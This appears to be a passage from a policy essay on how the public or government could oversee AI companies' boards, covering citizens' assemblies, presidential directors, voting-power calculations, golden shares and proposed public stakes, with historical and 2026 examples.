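An assembly of people drawn by lot could choose public-interest directors or trustees. Suppose 100 people met for four weekends, interviewed 12 candidates and elected two. The company could not win the voters over before the draw because nobody would know who they were. The nobles of medieval Venice similarly chose their doge through ten alternating rounds of lots and votes, which made it hard for any family to fix the result.

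The assembly could instead send some of its own members to the board. They would be more like the public than a professor or retired general would, but they would have to face experienced managers for years with little relevant training. Having the assembly choose directors from outside its own membership avoids much of this problem.

Random selection isn't fully random, because people can decline. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations in 2019, and about 1,750 people, or one in 17, said they were willing to take part. Organizers picked 110 of them. Organizers can correct for differences in age or education, but it is harder to correct for whatever makes some people more willing to take part than others.

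Removing a director chosen by an assembly takes more planning than with the other methods, because an assembly usually disbands when its work is done. A permanent council might solve this. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had one since 2019, made up of 24 citizens who choose subjects for temporary assemblies and follow up on their recommendations. A similar council could question an AI company's public-interest directors several times a year and call a new assembly if it wanted to dismiss a director.

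### What OpenAI's critics asked for

The California groups that opposed OpenAI's restructuring wanted independent directors, but they put less emphasis on who should choose them. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), signed by leaders of dozens of nonprofits, unions and foundations, asked the state to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to separate nonprofits with strong boards free from control by OpenAI's managers and investors. It did not propose a way for the public to choose the board members.

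Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, took a similar position in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. He did not object to every conversion from nonprofit to for-profit, but he wanted "an independent entity that comes out the other end." In *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit*, Public Citizen also demanded that the money go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI.

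The petition's model was California's treatment of nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit in the 1990s, when regulators insisted on independent foundations to hold the charitable money. This precedent is good evidence that a state can separate a charity from a company, but it does not settle who governs the charity later, because a foundation that starts out independent can have a board that chooses its own successors.

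Many of the same people now campaign as EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition said text messages between Sam Altman and Microsoft executives raised questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. It asked California's attorney general to secure independent governance. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), it said it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks to investors.

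AI companies have asked the public for advice. In its May 2025 letter to the attorney general, OpenAI cited a commission of civic leaders it had created to advise the company. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental model. Neither effort gave anyone outside the company a vote on its board.

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. A public-interest director could serve on that committee, which would be a narrower job than representing the public on everything the company does.

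### What happened when German companies could drop worker directors

The best evidence on giving board seats to people other than shareholders comes from Germany. Workers at large companies there elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the effects in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021).

A 1994 change in German law let the researchers compare similar companies with and without worker directors. Simply comparing all companies with and without them would be misleading, because the two groups differ in size, age and industry. Until August 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board seats. The new law exempted smaller companies formed after that date but kept the rule for existing ones, so a company formed in July 1994 had to keep worker directors, while a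 similar one formed in September did not. The researchers also checked their results against another type of company, whose rules did not change on that date.

The study found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their work. Economists had long worried that worker directors would instead scare off investment, because owners would expect workers to demand a share of the returns. Wages at these companies did not rise more than elsewhere, and there was no clear effect on profits.

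These results weaken the claim that investors will abandon any company that gives outsiders a seat. But they suggest that a few seats may not change who benefits from the company. The most likely reason is that worker directors held only a third of the votes, so the shareholders' representatives could outvote them. Even at the largest German companies, where workers have half the seats, the shareholders' side can ultimately choose the chair, who can break ties. In a 2022 review of research from several countries, Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy found mostly small effects. Their explanations included workers' limited authority and the informal ways workers in these countries could already influence managers.

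Minority seats can't be the whole explanation, since worker directors with no influence would not have changed investment. They may have improved communication or bargained over where the company spent its money. Public-interest directors might find this harder, because worker directors know the business from the inside and often have a union's support. The study also measured wages and investment, not harm to people outside the company, so it can't show whether a public-interest director would prevent a dangerous release.

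The public's influence at an AI company would depend heavily on how many seats it held and on which body. If the public held two of Anthropic's seven board seats, those two directors could change the result only when the other five split three to two. Three of the Trust's five seats would give the public much more influence, because a majority of trustees chooses most of the company's directors. At OpenAI, the most useful seats would be on the Safety and Security Committee, because it can halt releases.

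### Can ordinary people judge technical evidence?

Citizens' assemblies have handled difficult subjects. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 people to study voting systems for most of a year. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend a fairly complicated one, the single transferable vote. About 58% of voters then supported it in a referendum, just short of the 60% it needed.

An Irish assembly heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners about abortion in 2016 and 2017. About 64% of its members voted to allow abortion for any reason, and 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban in 2018. Voters were less in line with a later assembly in 2024, when they rejected two amendments that grew out of its work, although the government had changed the wording.

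Michigan gives citizens chosen by lot more power, and its experience suggests that lay members can learn a lot and still be unable to tell when an expert is wrong. Since a 2018 reform, 13 people picked at random from a pool of applicants have drawn the state's election districts. In 2023 federal judges threw out 13 districts in the Detroit area because the commission, following its expert advisers, had relied too heavily on race.

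Judging an AI model would be harder than any of these tasks, since the evidence is often secret and can change within weeks, but choosing a director is easier. Hospital trustees hire surgeons without being able to operate, and an assembly could similarly ask candidates which test results would make them delay a model. It would still need help finding good candidates, and whoever drew up the shortlist would have a lot of influence. Open applications would reduce that influence, as would letting the assembly call its own witnesses.

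### How the proposal does on the six tests

An assembly that chose some of the trustees, with a permanent council to supervise them, would do better than a self-perpetuating board on several of the six tests. The table assumes that the company has no control over the assembly or the council.

| Test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Selection | Better, because neither the company nor the sitting trustees would fill these seats |
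| Reasons | Better, if the council could demand answers in confidence |
| Removal | Better, because people with no stake in the company could dismiss a trustee |
| Disclosure | Little change unless the rules required trustees to publish more |
| Independence | Better at the time of appointment, but managers would still control most of the information |
| Public authorization | Depends on who created the assembly |

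The last test is the hardest to pass. A lottery can produce a group that resembles the public, but that doesn't give the group a right to decide for everyone else. Ireland's parliament set up the abortion assembly, and voters made the final decision. If Anthropic set up an assembly under its own charter, the members' authority would come from Anthropic, which could presumably end the arrangement. Universities and charities that nominated directors would have the same problem, since nobody elected them to choose overseers. A law could authorize the nominators without letting ministers pick the directors, but a later legislature could change the method if it disliked the results.

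Even a well-designed American assembly would represent only about 4% of the people in whose name AI trustees act. A global assembly is possible. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world, chosen by a lottery weighted by population, to discuss climate change, mostly online, but it had no power over the governments it addressed.

A global assembly for AI trustees would face more resistance if it had real power. In a group of 100 that matched the world's population, about 35 members would come from India and China and four from the United States. The US government would probably object to letting such a group choose who controls the board of one of the country's most important AI companies. It might accept an assembly drawn from several democracies, but that assembly would leave out many of the people the technology could harm.

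## Should the government appoint some of the directors?

Elected officials have the public mandate that trustees, charities and citizens chosen by lot lack. If a law let the president or a governor appoint two of an AI company's directors, voters could replace the official who made the appointments. The arrangement would also meet much of Paul Tucker's test for unelected power, because legislators would define the directors' job and could change it later.

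A board seat also brings information early. Regulators often learn of a problem only when a company reports it or a victim complains. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs about seven weeks before the public heard of the Hugging Face break-in. A director can ask questions before the company acts, and Delaware law gives directors a broad right to see the company's records.

The United States has put government directors on the boards of private companies since at least 1816, when the charter of the Second Bank of the United States let the president appoint five of its 25 directors. The results since then have mostly been disappointing.

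### The American record

| Company | Seats the president filled | Special powers of those directors |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific Railroad, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | Places on every committee, inspections of the line, reports to the interior secretary |
| Comsat, under a 1962 law | 3 of 15 | None |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, until 2008 | 5 of 18 at each | None |

The Union Pacific built the eastern part of the first transcontinental railroad with federal loans and land, so the government had good reason to watch how the company spent the money. In 1864 Congress raised the number of directors appointed by the U.S. president from two to five, alongside 15 elected by the stockholders. The five had to visit the line as often as they needed to understand its condition, and to answer any question from the secretary of the interior. But Congress let the company's board set their pay.

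Meanwhile, the railroad's insiders were robbing it through Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they controlled. They awarded it contracts at inflated prices, which, according to the Federal Judicial Center, moved the railroad's money into the directors' pockets. The scandal broke in 1872, when the public learned that the insiders had also given Crédit Mobilier stock to politicians. According to the magazine Trains, a federal commission later put the profit from the construction fraud at $23.3 million and called the railroads' management "a national disgrace."

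One of the government's directors was part of the scandal. James Brooks, a New York congressman whom President Andrew Johnson had appointed to the railroad's board, acquired Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name. The House of Representatives censured him in 1873.

Later government directors may have been more useful for their reports than for their votes. In 1886 they suggested new legislation in a report that the interior secretary sent to the Senate, *Letter from the Secretary of the Interior, transmitting report of government directors*. But a government director can also sound like the company's advocate. In remarks that the Omaha Daily Bee printed in 1890, one who had looked into Nebraskans' hostility to the railroad said that two-thirds of the state's settled land would still be a desert waste without the locomotive.

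When Congress set up Comsat, a satellite communications company, it refused to hand satellites entirely to the existing communications companies but also rejected government ownership, as Levin (1965) explains in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*. Lee Loevinger, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalled in his oral history (COMSAT History, *Lee Loevinger*) that the bill was close to an impasse in the Senate when he suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. He thought this probably did as much as anything to break the deadlock. The presidential seats were therefore a way to pass the bill as well as to oversee the company.

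The part of the law titled *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation* set up Comsat as a for-profit company, not a government agency. The president chose its entire first board, with the Senate's consent. Once Comsat had stockholders, communications companies elected six directors, other stockholders elected six, and the president appointed three. COMSAT History's *David Melamed* describes how the first board had to plan a satellite system before anyone knew whether it could make money, and then sell shares in the company. In 1965 Comsat launched Early Bird, the first commercial satellite to hold a fixed position above the Earth.

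The three presidential directors seem to deserve little credit for this. Congress required the Senate to confirm them but gave them no duties of their own and nobody to report to. Lyndon Johnson's first choices were the chairman of General Motors, the head of the country's main labor federation and the president of the University of California. All three were prominent, but it was unclear what any of them was supposed to do for the public that the other 12 directors would not.

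Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, combined private shareholders with a public mission, somewhat like AI companies today. The president appointed five directors at each company for one-year terms. Both companies misstated their profits by billions of dollars around 2000, and the presidential directors did not expose it. George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004. Congress abolished them in 2008, the same year the government took control of both companies.

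### Why these directors had so little influence

At the Union Pacific, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government's directors held between 25% and 28% of the board's votes. The elected directors could ignore the government's directors if they agreed with one another.

The railroad's government directors also lacked information about the deals that mattered most. They sat on all its committees, but the insiders made their money through a second company. An AI company could similarly do risky work through a subsidiary or partner, so a government director's right to information would have to cover those as well. At Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, one-year terms gave new directors little time to understand some of the most complicated accounts in American business.

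Even a well-informed government director may not know whom to serve. Goossen (2016) and a coauthor call the position "precarious," because governments invest for political reasons, such as saving jobs, that other shareholders may not share. A director who pursues those aims at the company's expense could breach a legal duty, but one who ignores them is much like any other director. When the US Treasury gained the right to elect directors at some of the banks it rescued after 2008, it settled this conflict by saying they would owe the same duties as everyone else on the board, but that removed much of the reason for having them.

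Government-appointed directors could work better at AI companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so a government director there could lawfully argue for the public's interests. Directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, so a government director would have the same legal duty as the others on those issues and would mainly need to carry it out more strictly.

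Giving the government most of the seats would solve the voting problem, but it might make the company part of the government. In *Michael A. Lebron, Petitioner v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist complained that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, had rejected his billboard for being political. Although Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for free-speech purposes, because the government had created it by a special law, for government aims, and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors.

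Anthropic would not fit that description exactly, because the government did not create it. But if presidential appointees ran its board and the model refused to answer a user's question, the user could plausibly complain of government censorship.

### What two government seats would do to Anthropic's board

On Anthropic's seven-seat board, the Trust's four directors can decide alone if they stay united, even if the co-founders' three oppose them.

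Suppose a new law added two government directors. The board would have nine seats, and five votes would win. If each group's directors always voted together, the Trust's four directors could no longer win alone, but any two groups could win together. The Trust's and the co-founders' directors would have seven votes, the Trust's and the government's six, and the co-founders' and the government's five.

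The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, quantifies this. It considers every order in which the groups could join a proposal and counts how often each group supplies the deciding votes. Three groups can join in six orders. On the nine-seat board, the second group to join always completes the majority, and each group comes second in two of the six orders. Each group therefore has a third of the voting power, even though the government has only two of the nine seats.

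The result is different with one government seat. An eight-seat board would still need five votes to pass a measure. The Trust's directors would need one ally, while the other two groups would have four votes between them, so together they could block the Trust's directors but not pass anything on their own. The Trust's group would supply the deciding votes in four of the six orders in which the three groups could vote, and each of the other groups would do so in one.

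Giving the chief executive a tie-breaking vote would change this again. loops reported that Anthropic's charter had such a rule shortly before the offering. Dario Amodei does not hold a Trust seat, so he would probably side with the co-founders' directors in a four-to-four tie. Any two groups voting together could then win, and the single government seat would have a third of the power. On a nine-seat board, the rule would matter only if someone was absent or abstained.

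| Board | Trust's share of power | Co-founders' share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven seats (4, 3) | All | None | No seat |
| Eight seats (4, 3, 1) | Two-thirds | One-sixth | One-sixth |
| Eight seats, chief executive breaks ties | One-third | One-third | One-third |
| Nine seats (4, 3, 2) | One-third | One-third | One-third |

The co-founders would gain as much from the two extra seats as the government would. Their directors can't outvote a united Trust now, but on a nine-seat board they could with the government's help. Such an alliance is plausible if the company wants to release a model quickly and the president wants to stay ahead of China. Adding government directors to strengthen public oversight could therefore weaken the trustees already responsible for it.

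Congress could avoid this by giving the Trust five of the nine seats and leaving two for the general vote. The government's directors then couldn't block anything the Trust's directors agreed on, but they would still see the board's papers and could argue their case.

Real directors don't always vote in groups. If all nine voted independently, the government's two would have two-ninths of the power, in line with their seats. Directors also may not use the voting power they have. Comsat's original board was divided into groups of six, six and three, and decisions needed eight votes, so any two groups could also win there. In theory, the president's three directors had a third of the power, but nothing suggests that they used it to play the other groups against each other.

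### What would a government director have done in 2026?

Anthropic had two serious disputes with the US government in 2026. They give some idea of the instructions a presidential appointee might have received.

Early in the year, the Defense Department wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on what the military does, and that it could not rely on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

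On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism, while an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

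A director who answered to the president would presumably have been told to vote for the Pentagon's terms. But the government was the customer in the contract and the opponent in the lawsuit, so the other directors would have had good grounds to exclude its appointees from both discussions, and those appointees might have had the least influence on the issue the president cared about most.

Tucker's principles partly support the Pentagon, because elected politicians should decide how a democracy fights its wars. But Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to sell their models for every lawful use. Officials who disliked Anthropic's terms could also buy from a rival without having a seat on Anthropic's board.

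The second dispute was about whether Anthropic could offer its best models. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist largely to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

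The best argument for such an order is that officials may know of a foreign threat they can't describe publicly. The best argument against it is that neither the company nor the public can judge a danger nobody has explained. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Investors must also consider the risk of further disputes, and Hoffman and colleagues put "Trump risk" in the headline of their article on Anthropic's prospectus.

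A government director with a security clearance might have raised the concern months before June, when Anthropic could have changed its plans more easily. But the order showed that the government can stop a model without any votes on the board. A board seat would therefore increase officials' knowledge more than their power.

Orders are also easier to challenge than board votes. Anthropic could take the supply-chain designation to court, where the government had to defend it in public. If a president's appointees had quietly helped outvote the Trust's directors, outsiders might never have learned of it. Officials can best claim to act for the public when they use laws and orders that the public can see.

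### Can the president dismiss them?

Government directors who can lose their seats over one vote will seldom defy the president. Congress used to protect some officials from such dismissals. For example, a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving a cause. The ABA Journal describes their dismissal as part of a wider campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

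Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional, overturning a 1935 precedent. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. According to the majority, executive power includes issuing binding rules, deciding cases against private parties and suing on behalf of the United States. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look very weak.

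In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding the protection for its governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition." Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegedly false statements on mortgage agreements, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. The allegations came from Bill Pulte, Trump's housing finance regulator. A ban on dismissal without cause therefore protects officials only to the extent that courts are willing to examine the alleged cause.

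Directors of an AI company could not claim a tradition like the Fed's, but they might not need one to be protected from removal. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's concession that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power." A director who votes on a private company's business does not issue rules or prosecute anyone, so a court might let Congress protect that director. A court would be less likely to allow this if the director could veto models on the government's behalf, because that resembles regulation.

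Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show what can happen without such protection. A federal agency has controlled both companies since 2008, and Fannie Mae states that its directors exercise their authority as the agency directs. The agency's head was protected from dismissal until the Supreme Court found that protection unconstitutional (Fortune, 2021). Three days after Pulte was sworn in as head of the agency in March 2025, he removed eight of Fannie Mae's directors and six of Freddie Mac's and made himself chair of both boards (The Real Deal, *Trump-appointed FHFA director overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac boards*, 2025).

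Senator Reed's office complained in a letter that many of the new directors seemed to owe their seats to personal, political or business connections. One of them, who had worked for Elon Musk's companies, resigned after one day. Reed is a Democrat and had political reasons to object, but Democrats have also given these seats to allies. In 2000, Bill Clinton appointed his former aide Rahm Emanuel to Freddie Mac's board. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee more than $7 trillion of mortgages, so poor oversight could affect the whole economy.

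Two government directors on a board of nine could do much less harm than a regulator who controls every seat. Still, the president could tell them how to vote, and the other seven directors would know that.

### What fixed terms and split appointments could still protect

A fixed six-year term would offer little protection if the president could end it at any time. It would still have some value, because a new president would have to dismiss the previous president's directors openly instead of waiting a few months for their terms to expire.

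Corporate rules might add some protection, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting was a private nonprofit whose directors the president appointed. When Trump tried to remove three of them in April 2025, the corporation changed its bylaws to require a two-thirds board vote for any removal. The Justice Department sued the three for staying on, and Congress took away the corporation's federal funding that summer.

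Senate confirmation would make it harder for a president to replace dismissed directors with loyalists. If a president dismissed both government directors from Anthropic's nine-seat board and the Senate refused to confirm successors, the Trust's directors would again outnumber the co-founders' four to three.

But empty seats also cause problems, especially on a board that needs the government's directors for a quorum. In 2004 George W. Bush filled two seats on Amtrak's board without Senate confirmation. In a memo, the House Subcommittee on Railroads questioned whether those appointments were valid, because it was unclear whether Amtrak's directors were federal officers.

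The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority for some decisions. On the nine-seat board, requiring six votes to approve a risky release would give the Trust's directors a veto again, because the other two groups have only five votes. It would also slow decisions, which could be dangerous if the board needed six votes to shut a model down, so the higher threshold should apply only to releases.

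Splitting the appointments would do more to limit any one official's influence. The regional Federal Reserve Banks already split theirs. Hackley (1970) explains in *Should Requirements with Respect to the Selection of Reserve Bank Directors Be Changed* that local member banks elect six of each Reserve Bank's nine directors and the Federal Reserve Board appoints the other three. At Anthropic, the US president could appoint one government director, and the governors of several states could jointly appoint the other. The president could not dismiss the states' choice.

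This would also change how voting power is divided. With groups of four, three, one and one, the Trust's directors could win with any single ally, and the other three groups could beat them only by uniting. Across the 24 orders in which four groups can join a proposal, the Trust's group would supply the deciding votes in 12 and each of the others in four. The Trust's directors would so have half the power instead of a third, and the president's share would fall from a third to a sixth. State officials can also act politically, as Hershey's trustees learned, but a governor and a president would not often want the same favor from the company at the same time.

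If the main aim is to keep the government informed, it may not need a vote on the board. A member of the OpenAI Foundation's board already attends the business's board meetings as an observer. A government observer could do the same, with a clear agreement about which dangers to report and to whom. Observers generally don't owe the company a director's duties, so an observer who reported a failed safety test would face less of a conflict than a director would. But the company might still settle sensitive matters before the observer arrived, and the observer could only warn someone with the power to stop a release.

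## Should the government hold a golden share?

A government director can speak on every decision, but the other directors can outvote them. A golden share gives the government no say in most decisions but a veto over a few, which the company's charter lists. The company needs the government's written consent before it takes any of these. The share doesn't let the government propose a sale, choose the chief executive or set a budget, and it usually carries no claim on profits.

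The list normally includes changes to the charter itself, because otherwise the directors and other shareholders could abolish the veto and then do whatever it had prevented.

### What the list could contain at an AI company

| Decision that needs consent | What the veto would guard against |
|---|---|
| Selling control of the company, or moving its headquarters or legal home abroad | An owner or government that doesn't accept the company's commitments |
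| Changing the mission in the charter | Directors dropping the public purpose once it becomes expensive |
| Abolishing the trustees or reducing their powers | Founders, employees or investors getting rid of the people who restrain them |
| Giving another organization the weights of the most capable models | Permanent loss of control, because anyone with the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) can run and alter it |

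The third veto would fill a gap at Anthropic. The co-founders and employees can apparently override the Trust by acting together, and both groups own stock. With a golden share, they would also need the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the company.

At OpenAI the change would be smaller. California's attorney general already gets advance notice of a change of control or mission, but he has to persuade a judge to stop it. With a golden share, OpenAI would need his approval to go ahead.

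But a veto can't make anybody act. It would not have filled the Trust's empty seat or made OpenAI's managers ask more questions before the Hugging Face break-in. It might even protect trustees who do their job badly, since the holder could block a reform as easily as a power grab.

A veto over model releases would be a much larger power than a veto over the decisions in the table. Those decisions might come up once in several years, and a lawyer can usually tell when one is happening. AI companies release models several times a year, and the holder would need specialists and test results to judge each one quickly. Each week of delay could also cost the company a great deal, so the holder would always have bargaining power. The government hardly needs a share for this purpose, as its June 2026 order to Anthropic showed.

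The fourth item therefore needs careful wording. Companies routinely run their models on computers they rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If "giving another organization the weights" covered every such arrangement, the holder could stop almost any release.

### Britain's shares and the European court's test

Britain made golden shares well known in the 1980s, when it sold state-owned companies but still cared who bought them. Some of these shares capped the stake one investor could hold, and others let ministers block the sale of important assets.

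A golden share protects a company's independence only while the government wants it to, and ministers did not always use these powers fully. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in 1987, the government threatened to use its share to keep control of Britoil's board. It gave way a few months later, after BP offered assurances about its plans in Scotland. The share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to last until the end of 1990, but the government gave it up in 1989 and Ford bought the company.

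The European Union requires its members to let capital move freely between them, and golden shares can discourage foreign investors. In June 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down France's and Portugal's arrangements but upheld Belgium's.

The court treated a golden share as a restriction on investment even if it applied equally to citizens and foreigners. A government could still justify the restriction if it served a legitimate public interest and went no further than necessary. Investors also had to be able to know in advance when the government might refuse approval, and to challenge a refusal in court.

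France required a minister's approval before anyone's stake in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed certain levels. The court accepted that France had good reason to secure its oil supply in a crisis, but investors had no way to know what would lead the minister to refuse. Belgium's golden shares in a pipeline company and a gas company gave its minister more limited powers. The minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, had to meet strict deadlines, and could act only if the decision threatened energy policy. The minister also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

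Britain lost its case in 2003. Its golden share in BAA, which ran Heathrow airport, let the government block the sale of certain airports, and BAA's rules also stopped any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes. The court rejected Britain's argument that this was ordinary company law. The court later ruled against the Netherlands and Portugal too.

The court was protecting investors. It didn't decide whether golden shares had served the public well, and its rulings don't bind the United States. But its test also suits an AI company, because a veto with clear limits is harder to abuse.

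### The share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 Japan's Nippon Steel completed its purchase of U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion. President Trump had first opposed the deal but approved it after Nippon promised more investment and agreed to a golden share. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews."

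Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reprints the part of U.S. Steel's charter that lists ten kinds of decision, some with exceptions. The company can't do any of the following without consent:

| Subject | What needs consent | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Changing or waiving its terms | None |
| Name and home | Changing the name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving the legal home abroad | None |
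| Investment | Cutting or delaying promised spending | None |
| Plants | Closing, idling or selling one | June 2027 for Granite City Works in Illinois, June 2035 for the others |
| Pay | Reducing employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Prices | Charging less than 85% of a market index, on average, over six months | None |
| Acquisitions | Buying a significant American competitor | None |
| Trade cases | Rejecting the government's recommendations | None |
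| Supplies | Making major changes to where it gets steel and raw materials in the United States | None |
| Foreign aid | Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | None |

The vetoes over plants and investment fit the stated aim of protecting American steelmaking, but the veto over prices lets the government intervene heavily in ordinary business decisions. This share would probably fail the European test, because the published terms include little about when the government should refuse consent. The companies had also not published the full security agreement when *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (Associated Press, 2025) described it.

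The charter names Trump personally. While he is president, he or someone he designates decides whether to consent, and under any other president the Treasury and Commerce departments decide. The White House told the Associated Press that the power belonged to "whoever the president is," which contradicts the charter.

In November 2025, Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the veto (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). He also used the share's right to appoint a director, choosing David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Both keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

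By then the administration had used the share as a threat. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, where it had idled the last working blast furnace in 2023. According to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that Trump would use the golden share, and the company dropped the plan. U.S. Steel said it had found a way to keep the work going but would not discuss the White House's account.

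The veto may not have applied. U.S. Steel had promised to keep paying all of the roughly 800 workers, so it could have argued that it was not idling the plant. The company gave way, so nobody had to settle the question. Threatening a veto can therefore let the government block decisions that aren't on the written list.

The outcome was good for Granite City. U.S. Steel announced in *U. S. Steel Restarts Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2026) that it had restarted a furnace there and hired about 400 people. It credited customer demand and did not mention the golden share. Demand and the golden share may both have mattered, but the government's veto over closing the plant expires in 2027.

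The share also affected the steelworkers' union, which had no part in the deal. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that it gave the union some job protections before contract talks began. But labor scholars expected the company to bargain more cautiously because it could no longer freely change its investment plans. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, called the share "a wild card" under a president who isn't consistently pro-union. *USW says it’s reached a tentative contract agreement with U.S. Steel* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the two sides reached a tentative contract in November. There is no public sign that Trump used the veto to influence it.

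### China's small stakes

Chinese authorities use what they call special management shares. A state body buys about 1% of a technology company's subsidiary and receives far greater rights than an ordinary 1% shareholder. The business-intelligence company Sayari (2026) explains that the shares were meant to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some control.

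In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, NZ Herald reports. A fund set up by the internet regulator has since made several such investments through affiliates. In 2020 one affiliate bought into the main domestic subsidiary of Weibo, a social network, and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors, according to Daily Sabah. The next year another affiliate bought 1% of a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat in TikTok owner* reports that a government official, Wu Shugang, joined that subsidiary's board.

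The Alibaba case is the clearest evidence of what these stakes are for. People familiar with the purchase told NZ Herald that the regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023 to tighten control over content on the video service Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The legal scholar Angela Zhang says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that such stakes have let the government veto important company decisions.

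It is much harder to identify a decision that a state-appointed director changed, because China's regulators already had great power over these companies. They had blocked the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, and barred the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. A manager who drops a controversial program may be obeying the director or trying to avoid punishment by regulators.

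Government control over content would be especially dangerous at an AI company, because the content includes every answer its models give users. A government with that power could influence how millions of people learn about its own policies. The company's charter should therefore state that the golden share gives no say over those answers.

### Proposals for the government to own part of AI companies

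The best-known American proposals of 2025 and 2026 would give the government ordinary shares, not just a veto.

| Proposer | What the government or public would receive | Votes and board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | 5% of OpenAI, if rivals such as Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta gave similar stakes | Undecided |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Half of each major AI company's stock, through a one-time tax paid in shares | Voting rights and board representation |
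| Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar | Tax paid in shares, in proportion to the classes that already exist | Those of the existing classes |
| Trump administration | A public stake in leading AI companies | Undecided |

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Altman's more specific offer became public in July, on the condition that rivals take part, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Sanders's plan would eventually send money to ordinary Americans (Fortune, 2026), and his bill also covers makers of AI chips (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*).

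Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, wants the Treasury to have the same interest as other investors in protecting the value of its shares. His plan might give the government little power at Anthropic, because the Treasury would presumably not receive the Trust's or the co-founders' single-share classes, and the other classes can't outvote the co-founders.

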